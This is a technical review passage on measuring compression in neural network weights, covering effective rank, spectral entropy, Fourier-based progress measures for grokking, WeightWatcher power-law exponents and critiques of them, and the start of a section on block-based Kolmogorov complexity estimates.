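A matrix usually stretches some inputs more than others. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Every other input is a mixture of these two perpendicular directions, so the matrix stretches it by a factor between 1 and 3. The factors 3 and 1 are the singular values of the matrix. Any matrix W splits up in the same way:

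W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here W sends each input direction vᵢ to the output direction uᵢ and scales it by the singular value σᵢ. The rank of W is the number of singular values above zero.

The plain rank tells us little about a trained network. Random starting values and noise leave nearly every singular value slightly above zero, so a matrix with three useful directions and 125 negligible ones still has rank 128. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, therefore proposed a version that can take fractional values. We divide each singular value by the total to get its share, compute the entropy of the shares (the spectral entropy of the weights), and take the exponential:

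pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ  H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ  effective rank = e^H

Del Giudice (2020), who applies such indices to psychological data, describes them as the equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance. Stable rank is a common alternative that squares the singular values and compares their sum with the largest square:

stable rank = Σσᵢ² / σ₁²

| Singular values | Shares | Effective rank | Stable rank |
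|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 each | 4 | 4 |
| 17, 1, 1, 1 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.80 | 1.01 |
| 128 × 128 matrix of random numbers | broad | about 103 | about 32 |

The stable rank squares the singular values, so the three weak directions in the second row add almost nothing to it, but they add 0.8 to the effective rank. The two measures agree only when all the non-zero singular values are equal, so a stable rank from one paper can't be compared with an effective rank from another.

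Neither measure depends on the overall size of a matrix, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the shares unchanged. This protects them only partly from weight decay. Suppose a matrix starts with four equal singular values and the gradient of the loss keeps only the first from shrinking. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1, the other three fall to a seventeenth of their original size in about 2,800 steps, and the effective rank drops from 4 to 1.80. The network has lost directions it was not using, but it may have learned nothing in that time. A memorising network would lose its unused directions too.

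Reparameterisation can have the same effect. Suppose the weight matrix feeding four ReLU neurons is the identity, which has an effective rank of 4. If we multiply the first neuron's incoming weights by 17 and divide its outgoing weights by 17, the function stays the same, but the singular values become 17, 1, 1 and 1 and the effective rank falls to 1.80.

### Two kinds of spectral entropy

Some papers use the term "spectral entropy" for the activations instead of the weights. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, run a set of inputs through the network and record the vector z that the last hidden layer produces for each. They then subtract the average vector and compute the covariance matrix, which describes how the entries of z vary together. Its eigenvalues λᵢ are the variances along perpendicular directions.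 With pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλⱼ, the normalised spectral entropy of the activations is

−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln d

where d is the number of entries in z. It is 1 when the activations vary equally in all directions and 0 when they vary in only one. DeMoss and colleagues, by contrast, compute the entropy from the singular values of the weights, and their method adds it to the loss as a penalty.

The two quantities also differ in their arithmetic, because a variance is a squared length. If the activations' spreads along four directions are in the proportions 17, 1, 1 and 1, their variances are in the proportions 289, 1, 1 and 1. The exponential of the entropy is 1.07 for these variances, but 1.80 for singular values in the proportions 17, 1, 1 and 1.

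The values for weights and activations can also vary independently. An identity matrix has the highest possible effective rank, but if all its inputs lie along one line, so do its outputs, and the entropy of the activations is zero. The value for activations, unlike the value for weights, therefore depends on which inputs the researcher chooses.

Low activation entropy does not guarantee generalisation. Truong and colleagues saw entropy fall in every transformer run that grokked, but it also fell in multilayer perceptrons (plain stacks of fully connected layers) that never grokked. They conclude that in their setting the fall is necessary but not sufficient for grokking. Entropy measures how many directions the activations use, and activations can use only a few directions without encoding the right answer.

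### Falling rank across tasks

*Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest early evidence on weight spectra. Yunis, Patel and colleagues started with the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied on modular addition, and varied the weight decay and the share of the addition table used for training.

| Training share | Weight decay | Generalisation | Weight matrices |
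|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | none | none within the training budget | no low-rank solution |
| 30% | 1 | delayed (grokking) | low rank |
| 70% | none | gradual | lower rank |
| 90% | none | yes | low rank from early in training |

The run with 90% of the table is the most informative, because weight decay cannot have caused its low rank. Many of its singular values exceeded 1, and its weights had a much larger norm than those of the grokked network, but a few directions dominated. So the low rank that accompanied generalisation was more than a by-product of small weights. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) disputes their claim that the rank falls at the same moment as the test loss, but not that low rank accompanies generalisation.

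Yunis and colleagues then followed four larger networks: an image classifier on CIFAR-10, an image generator on MNIST, a speech recogniser and a language model trained on Wikipedia text. The effective rank fell in nearly all of the weight matrices, though less dramatically than in grokking and without a sudden transition. To test whether the directions with the largest singular values mattered most, they removed the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last layer's. The networks performed almost as well as before, without any retraining. Keeping only the smaller half gave a much poorer approximation.

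Stronger weight decay produced lower ranks in all four networks, until too much made all the singular values collapse. The penalty that weight decay places on a matrix is proportional to the sum of its squared singular values. Because the large ones do most to reduce the loss, removing the small ones lowers the penalty with little increase in loss. Some networks with very strong decay still performed well at a much lower rank. Yunis and colleagues nevertheless hesitate to say that lower rank means better generalisation, because the minimum rank a task needs is unknown.

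Their random-label control is the most relevant to memorisation. They trained a multilayer perceptron on CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels until it made no training errors. The middle layers had a low effective rank with true labels and a much higher one with random labels. With true labels, the strongest output directions of each layer also matched the strongest input directions of the next. With random labels, this alignment appeared early in training and then disappeared. The alignment developed without weight decay, so it must come from the structure of the data and how gradient descent fits it.

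This is good evidence that memorising takes more directions than learning a pattern, at least in one small network on one data set. The researchers concede that they cannot explain precisely how low rank relates to generalisation, and that high-rank solutions might also generalise. The formula they print for effective rank is the entropy H, without the exponential, and they divide it by the full rank to compare layers. The result still shows whether effective rank rises or falls within one matrix, but a perfectly even spectrum scores 0.038 in a matrix with 128 directions and 0.012 in one with 512. Wide layers can therefore look more compressed than narrow ones when they are not.

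### Frequencies for modular addition

Effective rank treats all directions alike. A researcher who knows the rule can instead measure how much of a matrix's strength lies in the directions that the rule needs. For modular addition, those directions are waves, because the network adds numbers by adding angles on a circle, where a sum that passes p wraps around automatically. It only needs the cosine and sine of each angle (2πkx/p for a number x), which it can combine with the school identity

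cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and the matching one for the sine. Here α and β are the angles of the two numbers.

One frequency k would be enough in principle, but small errors could change the answer. With p = 113, the correct answer scores cos 0 = 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer only about 2.6. A few frequencies are therefore enough to give a clear answer, whereas representing an arbitrary table of answers generally takes nearly all of them.

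Two common measures of this concentration are the Gini coefficient, borrowed from the study of income inequality, and the inverse participation ratio (IPR). For N frequencies with strengths s₁ to s_N,

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ sᵢ)

IPR = Σᵢ sᵢ⁴ / (Σᵢ sᵢ²)²

| Frequencies in use, out of 97, with equal strength | Gini | IPR |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 0 | 1/97, or about 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 |

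1/IPR equals the number of active frequencies when they are equally strong. The Gini coefficient separates a concentrated spectrum from an even one, but it hardly distinguishes five frequencies from one.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues computed both measures for their 48-layer transformer's embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each symbol. On subtraction modulo 97 with weight decay, both measures stayed low while the network memorised, rose steeply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and then remained high. Over the same period, a two-dimensional projection of the embedding changed from a disordered cloud into a ring, as the circle picture predicts.

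The direction of the change is clearer than its size. The researchers applied the Fourier transform both along the numbers and along the coordinates of each vector. Those coordinates have no natural order, so shuffling them would change the result without changing what the network can compute. The transform also spreads each frequency along the numbers over many combined modes, so five equal frequencies would score far below the 0.2 in the table. Because the formula uses strengths that are already squared, it gives extra weight to the strongest modes. Nanda and colleagues avoided the coordinate problem by transforming only along the numbers and measuring the length of the vector at each frequency.

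Their embedding had six strong frequencies, but later parts of the network made significant use of only five. Finding out which frequencies the network uses takes an intervention, because a spectrum shows only which ones are present in the weights.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues designed two such interventions. The logits for all 113 × 113 input pairs form a table for each candidate answer, and a two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites each table as a sum of waves. To calculate the restricted loss, they kept only the constant and the waves in x + y at the five key frequencies. To calculate the excluded loss, they deleted only the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs.

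These losses separate memorising from rule-following because a memorised answer spreads over all the waves. If a network stores one pair by raising a single logit for that pair alone, the change in that logit across all pairs is a table with one non-zero entry, and its Fourier transform has equal strength at all 12,769 waves. The restricted loss keeps about 20 of these, which hold less than 0.2% of the stored answer, while the excluded loss keeps almost all of it. A network that only memorises therefore has a high restricted loss and a low excluded loss, and one that only follows the rule has the reverse.

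During the first 1,400 epochs, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss while the restricted loss stayed high. The excluded loss then rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the researchers could tell that the rule grew during the long period before the test loss fell.

In the finished network, deleting all but the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the rest was slightly harmful noise. In a related test, removing the ten directions that correspond to the key frequencies from the neuron activations raised the loss to 5.27 nats, worse than the 4.73 nats (6.82 bits) of a uniform guess. Computing restricted and excluded loss changes only the final logits, so no later layer can compensate for the change or malfunction on unfamiliar values, which are the two main difficulties with removing layers or attention heads.

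*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applied the method to other group operations, including the composition of permutations, and found much the same sequence. The excluded loss fell and then rose, and test performance improved only after the restricted loss had started to fall. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) adapts the method to a parity task in which the correct answers form a checkerboard over a 48 × 48 grid of inputs. The restricted model keeps the output component that matches the checkerboard, and the excluded model removes it.

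### The need to know the basis

The main weakness of these measures, as the checkerboard shows, is that the researcher has to know the rule before measuring whether the network has learned it. *A Toy Model of Universality* raises the concern that the technique may not extend beyond one specific task. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. For modular addition, that means training the network to the end and identifying its key frequencies before calculating the restricted loss at epoch 2,000.

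The wrong basis can hide a simple solution completely, and multiplication modulo a prime shows how. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through all the non-zero numbers:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Discrete logarithms turn multiplication modulo p into addition modulo p − 1. The discrete logarithm of a number is its exponent when it is written as a power of a fixed base. For example, with base 3 and modulus 7, we can write 2 as 3² and 6 as 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which equals 5. A network can therefore multiply nonzero numbers with the same circular method as for addition if it arranges them by their logarithms. Zero has no logarithm and needs separate treatment.

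Suppose a network trained on multiplication modulo 97 stores a single pure wave over the numbers sorted by discrete logarithm. A researcher who sorts the numbers this way before taking the Fourier transform finds one frequency and an IPR of 1. If the researcher analyzes the same weights with the numbers in ordinary order, the wave (written as a complex exponential) has equal strength at all 96 non-constant frequencies, and the IPR is 1/96, almost the lowest possible value. A flat Fourier spectrum can therefore mean that the network has learned no rule, or that the researcher has sorted the numbers in the wrong order. For operations where the order of the inputs matters, such as composing permutations, no ordering of the elements makes single waves sufficient, and the researcher needs a more general transform built from matrices.

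Effective rank and the entropy of the activations avoid this problem because reordering the symbols does not change them, as long as the set of inputs stays the same. Truong and colleagues tested whether such a measure can stand in for a Fourier one. Across five runs on modular arithmetic, entropy tended to fall as the network's alignment with Fourier waves rose, with an average correlation of about −0.82. But entropy also fell in perceptrons that never generalised, so it cannot replace a test of whether the network uses the frequencies to compute its answers.

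### Small directions that matter

A layer's weak directions can be essential even when its effective rank is low. Suppose the strongest direction carries the same large value for every input, and three weak directions carry the answer. The singular values could be 17, 1, 1 and 1, which give an effective rank of 1.80, but keeping only the strongest direction would destroy the answer.

*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2026) reports a similar result in grokked networks. Xu simultaneously trained transformers with two or four layers on addition, multiplication and x² + y² modulo 97, using five strengths of weight decay. For each matrix in the shared layers, he took the difference between the final and initial weights, kept only the directions with the largest singular values, and added the result back to the initial weights. With 50 directions per matrix, the truncated change kept about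 88% of its energy (the sum of its squared singular values), but accuracy stayed at chance. Accuracy recovered only at around 80 to 100 directions. With 64 directions, it ranged from 3% to 87% and was lowest with the strongest decay.

A companion paper, *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026), reports a starker result for networks trained on two operations. The networks scored about 1%, which is chance, when 64 of 128 directions were kept, and more than 99% with all 128. Multiplying the whole weight change by 0.95 or 1.05 also reduced accuracy to chance. Xu concludes that the learned rule uses the full rank of every matrix, and that the energy a truncation keeps is a poor guide to how much of the rule it preserves.

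The experiments support the point about energy better than the claim about full rank, because Xu truncated the change in the weights rather than the final weights. At the learning rate he used, weight decay alone shrinks the random initial weights to less than 1% of their size by the time these networks generalise. The change is the final weights minus the initial ones, so it contains nearly all of the initial randomness, with the sign reversed. Truncating the change and adding it back to the initial weights therefore removes some weak directions, but it also restores some of the noise that training had removed.

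The spectra are consistent with this explanation. In most of Xu's networks, the weight changes needed about half their directions to reach 90% of their energy, and 77% to 80% to reach 99%. A large square matrix of random numbers needs about 51% and 77%. The explanation would also account for why stronger decay made truncation more harmful, since stronger decay leaves smaller learned weights, so the same amount of returning noise does more damage.

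Tests on the final weights give different results. Nanda and colleagues cut the input to their network's answer scores down to ten directions, and the loss halved. Yunis and colleagues removed half the singular values from their four larger networks, which still worked. Xu himself finds that as his networks grok, a single direction comes to dominate the query and key matrices, which determine what the attention heads attend to. Truncating the final weights of Xu's networks directly would show whether their weak directions are indispensable. Truong points out that his result is compatible with a low effective rank, because a concentrated spectrum can still contain small singular values that the network needs.

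Xu also describes a compression method that does work on these networks. He took checkpoints from throughout training and found the main directions in which the full list of weights had moved. Five of these directions were enough to rebuild a network with 93–99% accuracy. Each direction contains as many numbers as the network has weights, about 315,000 for the smallest model. Sending the network this way would require all five directions plus the initial weights, or the random seed that generated them. This takes more bits than sending the final weights, although Xu calls the representation dramatically compact.

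## Power-law exponents of weight spectra

Effective rank summarises the singular values of a weight matrix as a count of directions. The power-law exponent, alpha (α), describes how quickly the strongest directions become rarer as their strength increases. A low α means that a few directions are far stronger than the rest, so a fall in α is a form of compression, measured by the number of directions. The theory behind α puts its best value at about 2 and predicts that a network will generalise worse if α falls below that. Researchers can compute α from a saved checkpoint without any data, but they disagree about whether it is informative about generalisation.

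### The spectrum of random weights

Suppose a layer's weight matrix W has N rows and M columns, with N at least as large as M. The matrix X = WᵀW/N has M eigenvalues, which are the squared singular values of W divided by N. Their histogram is the layer's eigenvalue distribution. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², the histogram of a large matrix approaches a shape that Marchenko and Pastur derived in 1967:

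ρ(λ) = (N/M) √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πσ²λ), where λ± = σ²(1 ± √(M/N))²

The density is zero below λ₋ and above λ₊. With σ = 1, the eigenvalues of a random 784-by-200 matrix lie between about 0.24 and 2.27, and those of a random 200-by-200 matrix between 0 and 4. Either matrix would almost never have an eigenvalue of 10, so a researcher who finds one in a trained layer can conclude that its weights are no longer independent random numbers of this kind.

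### Fitting the tail

In many trained layers the histogram has no sharp upper edge. It trails off in a long tail that looks roughly like a power law, ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α), above some starting point λ_min. The standard estimate from the n eigenvalues in the tail is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min)

If the tail consists of the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, the logarithms add up to 4.16 and α is 1.96. For 1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, they add up to 0.99 and α is 5.05. Like effective rank, α depends only on the ratios between eigenvalues, not on the overall size of the weights.

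The fitted exponent α depends heavily on λ_min, the eigenvalue where the tail is taken to start. WeightWatcher, the open-source tool that most of these studies use, tries many values of λ_min and keeps the one where the fitted curve lies closest to the data. Steep tails are hard to fit because they span a narrow range of eigenvalues. With 100 eigenvalues in the tail, the largest is typically about 100 times λ_min if α is 2, but only 2.5 times if α is 6, and many other curves fit equally well over such a narrow range. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2018) warn that the estimate works reasonably well only for exponents between about 1.5 and 3.5.

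### Heavy-tailed self-regularisation

Martin and Mahoney examined the layers of well-known image classifiers. In LeNet5, a small network from the 1990s that they retrained on MNIST, most eigenvalues of a 2,450-by-500 layer followed the Marchenko–Pastur shape up to about 3.5, and a few outliers reached as high as 25. In AlexNet, Inception and nearly every other large network, the spectrum had a heavy tail instead of this random-looking bulk. They concluded that training itself limits a network's complexity, even without weight decay or similar methods, and called this heavy-tailed self-regularisation.

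Their theory describes a progression from a random spectrum, through a bulk with outliers, to a heavy tail, and then to rank collapse, in which one or a few huge eigenvalues dominate. To test it, they trained a small version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes (the number of examples processed per weight update). As they reduced the batch size from 500 to 2, the spectra changed from random-like to heavy-tailed and test accuracy rose. The experiment links heavy tails to generalisation within one architecture, but LeNet5 reached 99.25% test accuracy without a heavy tail in the layer they examined.

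Later work matched the progression to ranges of α. In the summary by Mason-Williams and colleagues, a well-trained layer has an α between 2 and 6, an undertrained layer has an α above 6, and an overfitted layer has an α below 2.

| α | Share of tail eigenvalues above 10 × λ_min | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | overfitted |
| 2 | 10% | ideal |
| 4 | 0.1% | well trained |
| 7 | 0.0001% | undertrained |

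The lower boundary of 2 also has a mathematical basis. In an ideal power law with an exponent of 2 or less, the average eigenvalue is infinite, so in a finite matrix a handful of eigenvalues make up most of the total. The upper boundary of 6 is looser, and Martin and Mahoney consider the estimate unreliable over much of the range from 2 to 6.

### Anti-grokking

Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, tracked α in a network through grokking and long afterward. They trained a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 200 ReLU neurons on 1,000 MNIST images, 100 of each digit, and tested it on the standard 10,000 test images. The initial weights were eight times their normal size. The main experiment used no weight decay and ran for 10 million steps, or two million passes through the training images.

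Training accuracy levelled off between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, while test accuracy was still low. Test accuracy peaked at about a million steps, then fell to about 50%, although the network still classified every training image correctly. Prakash and Martin call this late drop anti-grokking. The table gives α at the end of each phase, with its spread across runs.

| Weight matrix | 100,000 steps (memorisation) | 1 million steps (best test accuracy) | 10 million steps (collapse) |
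|---|---|---|---|
| First (784 × 200) | 5.0 ± 0.7 | 3.6 ± 0.5 | 0.9 ± 0.4 |
| Second (200 × 200) | 2.9 ± 0.7 | 2.3 ± 0.2 | 1.3 ± 0.3 |
| Average | 4.0 ± 0.6 | 2.9 ± 0.2 | 1.1 ± 0.3 |

The runs used no weight decay, so it cannot have caused these changes. The exponent α fell as the network generalised and kept falling as test accuracy collapsed. If a falling α counts as compression, the network was still compressing during the collapse. Prakash and Martin report that α in the second matrix dropped below 2 before test accuracy fell, and they present this as an early warning that needs no test data.

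Prakash and Martin compared α with four other measures. The overall size of the weights rose throughout, and activation sparsity, the share of neurons with an output below a threshold, generally rose too. Local circuit complexity, which measures how much the outputs change when 10% of the weights are set to zero, stayed low during the collapse. Absolute weight entropy, −Σ|w| ln|w|, dropped sharply, which earlier work had taken as a sign of generalisation. It falls whenever weights larger than about 0.37 grow, so the drop may only reflect the growing weights. Prakash and Martin claim that only α identifies all three phases, but they did not test effective rank or stable rank, which might also have detected the collapse.

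The individual exponents are less informative than their trend. At 100,000 steps the network had memorised its images and generalised poorly, yet both matrices had exponents between 2 and 6. Prakash and Martin can classify the first matrix as underfitted only because they set the threshold at about 5. The values at the collapse are also doubtful. They lie below the range in which the estimate is reliable, and the formula above always gives a result greater than 1, so the value of 0.9 presumably came from a fit that had an upper cut-off as well.

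Prakash and Martin's second warning sign is the correlation trap. They randomly shuffle a layer's weights, which destroys any pattern but keeps their values, and compare the new spectrum with the Marchenko–Pastur shape. An eigenvalue far beyond the upper edge of that shape is a trap. It can arise because the weights no longer average zero. In a 200-by-200 matrix with σ = 1, a mean weight of 0.5 produces an eigenvalue of about 50, while the upper edge is at 4. At the collapse, the first matrix had 7.5 traps on average and the second had one.

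The evidence on traps is inconsistent, since the text reports none before the collapse but one table lists a trap in each matrix at peak test accuracy. In a comparison run with a weight decay of 0.01, α settled near 2 and test accuracy stayed close to its peak, even though the same table lists two traps in the first matrix and one in the second at the end of training. A few traps therefore do not imply a collapse. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) extends the work to a small transformer on modular addition, where test accuracy also collapses late in training, and detects the collapse mainly by the appearance of many traps.

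### Weight spectra and privacy leakage

If α reflects memorisation, it might also predict how much a network reveals about its training data. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, tested this with membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. The attack compares the target network with 64 "shadow" networks trained with and without the record. This takes a lot of computation, so a faster substitute computed from the weights would be useful. They trained 44 multilayer perceptrons on CIFAR-10 and another 44 on Volkert, a table of 58,310 records with 180 numerical features, varying depth, width, learning rate and weight decay.

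Preen and Smith measured the attack's overall success and the share of training records it identifies when it wrongly flags only one in 1,000 records from outside the training set. The table gives rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1. The log α-norm is the logarithm of Σλᵢ^α, so it depends on both the size of the weights and the shape of the spectrum. The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on training and test data.

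| Measure | Overall success, CIFAR-10 | Overall success, Volkert | Few false alarms, CIFAR-10 | Few false alarms, Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | −0.08 | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Log α-norm | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.41 |
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |

Stable rank predicted overall success better than the generalisation gap did. Together, the gap and the logarithm of stable rank explained 82% of the variance on CIFAR-10 and 62% on Volkert, compared with 43% and 38% for the gap alone. But Preen and Smith suspect stable rank is mainly a proxy for capacity, since larger matrices have higher values. Networks with a higher stable rank also had better test accuracy, so a network can generalise well and still reveal which records it was trained on.

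The results for α are weaker. Its correlation with overall success was near zero on one data set and clearly positive on the other. When few false alarms were allowed, lower α went with more leakage on both data sets, and α separated high-risk from low-risk networks moderately well, with scores of 0.75 and 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. These results merit further study, but they don't yet support using α as an audit, because there were only 44 networks per data set and the fitted models were not tested on new networks. They also don't show that α tracks memorisation within one network, because the comparison mixes networks of different shapes.

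### Rescaling the weights

Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that no measure in this family provides any information about generalisation. Their first argument is that whole layers of a ReLU network can be rescaled without changing the function it computes. Multiplying the weights of the first of two layers by b and dividing those of the second by b scales the first layer's eigenvalues by b². With b = 10, a largest eigenvalue of 5 becomes 500. Rescaling can therefore make a layer's largest eigenvalue, its total squared weight and its log α-norm as large as we like. It does not change the exponent, which depends only on ratios between eigenvalues.

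They add that averaging over both layers leads to the same conclusion, but this is not true of the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, which rises by 2 ln b in the first layer and falls by 2 ln b in the second, so its average stays the same. Their conclusion does hold for this measure if we rescale only one neuron, because increasing its incoming weights can raise the first layer's largest eigenvalue without limit, while the other neurons keep the second layer's from shrinking towards zero.

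Rescaling neurons separately can also change α without changing the function. In the earlier example of four ReLU neurons fed by an identity matrix, we can multiply the neurons' incoming weights by 1, √2, 2 and √8 and divide their outgoing weights by the same factors. The eigenvalues are then in the ratio 1:2:4:8, and α is 1.96, almost the ideal value. With the factors 1, √1.2, √1.4 and √1.6, α is 5.05. So α, like effective rank, is not a property of the function. It could still be informative about ordinarily trained networks, because ordinary training starts all the neurons in a layer at a similar scale.

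### Random layers in working networks

For α itself, Mason-Williams and colleagues rely on experiments with robust layers, whose weights can be replaced with random ones without the network losing its accuracy. In their 100 MNIST networks, every layer had an average α between 3.8 and 4.8 after training. They then reset one layer at a time to its initial weights.

| Layer reset to its initial weights | Mean α before the reset | Change in test accuracy (points) | Test images with the same answer as before |
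|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | −39.9 | 57% |
| 2 | 4.2 | −6.3 | 92% |
| 3 | 4.1 | −1.9 | 96% |
| 4 | 4.1 | −1.4 | 97% |
| 5 | 4.2 | −1.7 | 96% |
| 6 (output) | 3.8 | −7.0 | 91% |

After the reset, α scattered widely, often far above 6, even where accuracy hardly changed. Resetting to fresh random weights gave a similar scatter but reduced accuracy to chance. Across both kinds of reset, the average rank correlation between α and accuracy was −0.05.

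Resetting layers 2 to 5 lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 6.3 points and raised the loss by about 0.3 nats. Mason-Williams and colleagues treat a reset that preserves accuracy as a reparameterisation that preserves the function, but these changes show that this is only approximately true. Rescaling neurons, as described above, is a cleaner example because it leaves the function unchanged.

A more basic objection is that a layer with random weights really is untrained, so an α above 6 describes it correctly, even though the experiment shows that a network can work well with such a layer. The low correlation is also unsurprising, because initial weights and fresh random weights come from the same distribution and no measure computed from that layer alone could distinguish them. They differ in how well they fit the other layers. When Mason-Williams and colleagues instead ran test images through the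 networks and counted how often a layer's neurons switched on or off differently from before, the correlation with accuracy was −0.78.

Their result on false positives is harder to answer. They drew 10,000 random 512-by-512 matrices, and α fell between 2 and 6 in about 17% of them, so about one untrained layer in six would be judged well trained. For an untrained network with four 512-by-512 layers, the chance that all four fall in the range is below one in 1,000. The range is therefore a much less reliable sign of good training for a single layer than for a network in which every layer has to pass.

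The larger networks showed the same pattern. Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced each layer in turn with random weights, ten times per layer, and measured accuracy on ImageNet or in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in Wikipedia text.

| Network | Accuracy before | Mean α before | Rank correlation of α and accuracy after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 (images) | 73.3% | 3.4 | 0.006 |
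| ViT (images) | 79.1% | 4.3 | −0.036 |
| GPT-2 (text) | 39.1% | 3.9 | −0.038 |
| GPT-2 Large (text) | 43.9% | 4.0 | −0.134 |

In ViT, a transformer for images, replacing the weights that produce the queries, keys and values of one attention layer with random ones left accuracy at 77.8% on average, although the new weights had an average α of 18. The correlations between α and accuracy in this experiment are also calculated across random matrices. Their α values differ only through sampling noise, and no theory predicts that this noise would correlate with accuracy. But the experiment rules out using a layer's α to judge how much the network depends on that layer.

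### Training with a fixed exponent

Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained networks with α fixed in advance. They wrote each weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the directions. They chose singular values that gave a particular α, froze them and trained only the directions. Ten MNIST networks had α between 2 and 6, ten between 10 and 12, and ten between 18 and 20. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between the groups, and the group with the highest α reached 90.2%. All three groups did worse than ordinary networks, which reached 96.8%, probably because frozen singular values restrict what a network can learn. The experiment is also a weak test of the supposed ideal of 2, because several layers in the first group had an α of about 5.

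A related experiment began with all singular values equal to 1, so the spectrum had no tail and the fitted α was around 100,000.

| What the network could train | Final test accuracy | Final α |
|---|---|---|
| Directions only | 95.5% | about 100,000 |
| Singular values only | 37.2% | 10 |
| Both | 97.5% | 34 |

Here the worst network had the lowest α, and the best network's α was far outside the range from 2 to 6. The network with only its directions trained generalised well although its singular values never changed. So on this task, generalisation does not require a heavy tail or any other change in the spectrum.

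Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute the α between 2 and 6 usually found in well-trained networks partly to the usual starting weights and partly to the effect of gradient descent on the singular values. When they varied the initial spectrum, networks that started with a higher α tended to finish with a higher one. Those that started between 1 and 3 stayed in that range and never generalised, even though an α between 2 and 3 counts as well trained.

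They also question whether the tails follow a power law. When they pooled the eigenvalues of their 100 networks, a log-normal curve and two other alternatives fitted every layer significantly better than a power law did. Pooling may exaggerate the difference, since a mixture of power laws with different exponents is not a power law. In the large pre-trained networks, most comparisons were inconclusive, and a power law never fitted significantly better than a log-normal curve. It is therefore safer to treat α as a rough slope of the tail than as a power-law exponent.

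### Comparing checkpoints from one run

This evidence refutes the claim that α measures the quality of a trained network. Networks with very different values of α generalise about equally well, and rescaling the weights can change α without changing the function the network computes. A threshold such as 2 or 6 therefore does not mean the same thing for networks with different initial weights or architectures.

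Changes in α within one training run may still carry information about what the network is learning. Every checkpoint shares the same design, data and initial weights, which removes most of the reasons why α values are not comparable. In the run that started from equal singular values and trained both factors, α fell from 249 after the first epoch to 34 at the end, while test accuracy rose from 90.1% to 97.5%. α also fell as Prakash and Martin's network generalised. But a fall does not prove generalisation, because α also fell in the network where only the singular values were trained, and that network barely learned the task.

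Prakash and Martin had already conceded part of the criticism. They wrote that some layers might have an α near or below 2 and still generalise poorly, that some very well-trained networks have fairly large values of α, and that nobody fully understands why. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist presented an early version of their critique, *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant* (2025), at the same workshop as Prakash and Martin's paper. Martin and his co-authors do not seem to have published a reply to the longer version of the critique.

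Neither side has reported the random-label control that would test the narrower claim. If α also fell from 5 to about 2 in a network that can only memorise shuffled digit labels, the fall in Prakash and Martin's runs would reflect long training rather than generalisation. If α stayed high until the network overfitted, or never fell, that would be the first good evidence that α distinguishes generalisation from long training.

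## Block-based estimates of Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a matrix is the length of the shortest program that prints it. It reflects every pattern in the matrix, including many that effective rank and α miss because they depend only on singular values. Block-based methods estimate it by cutting a weight matrix into small squares, looking up each square's complexity in a table and adding up the results. A network compresses, by this measure, when the estimated number of bits needed to describe its weights falls.

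### Algorithmic probability

Suppose we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit and then run it on a fixed computer. We hit a particular program of length L with probability 2^(−L), so the output of a 10-bit program turns up at least once in 1,024 attempts on average. The algorithmic probability of a string s adds up all the ways of producing it:

m(s) = Σ 2^(−length(q)), over every program q that prints s

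Each program must mark its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. This ensures that the probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1.

Levin's coding theorem of 1974 links this probability to Kolmogorov complexity:

K(s) = −log₂ m(s) + O(1)

The last term stays below a constant that depends on the computer but not on s. So strings that random programs often print have short descriptions, and vice versa. Researchers can estimate a string's complexity by counting how often programs print it, instead of searching for the shortest program. The count can't be exact either, because some programs never halt.

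### A table from small Turing machines

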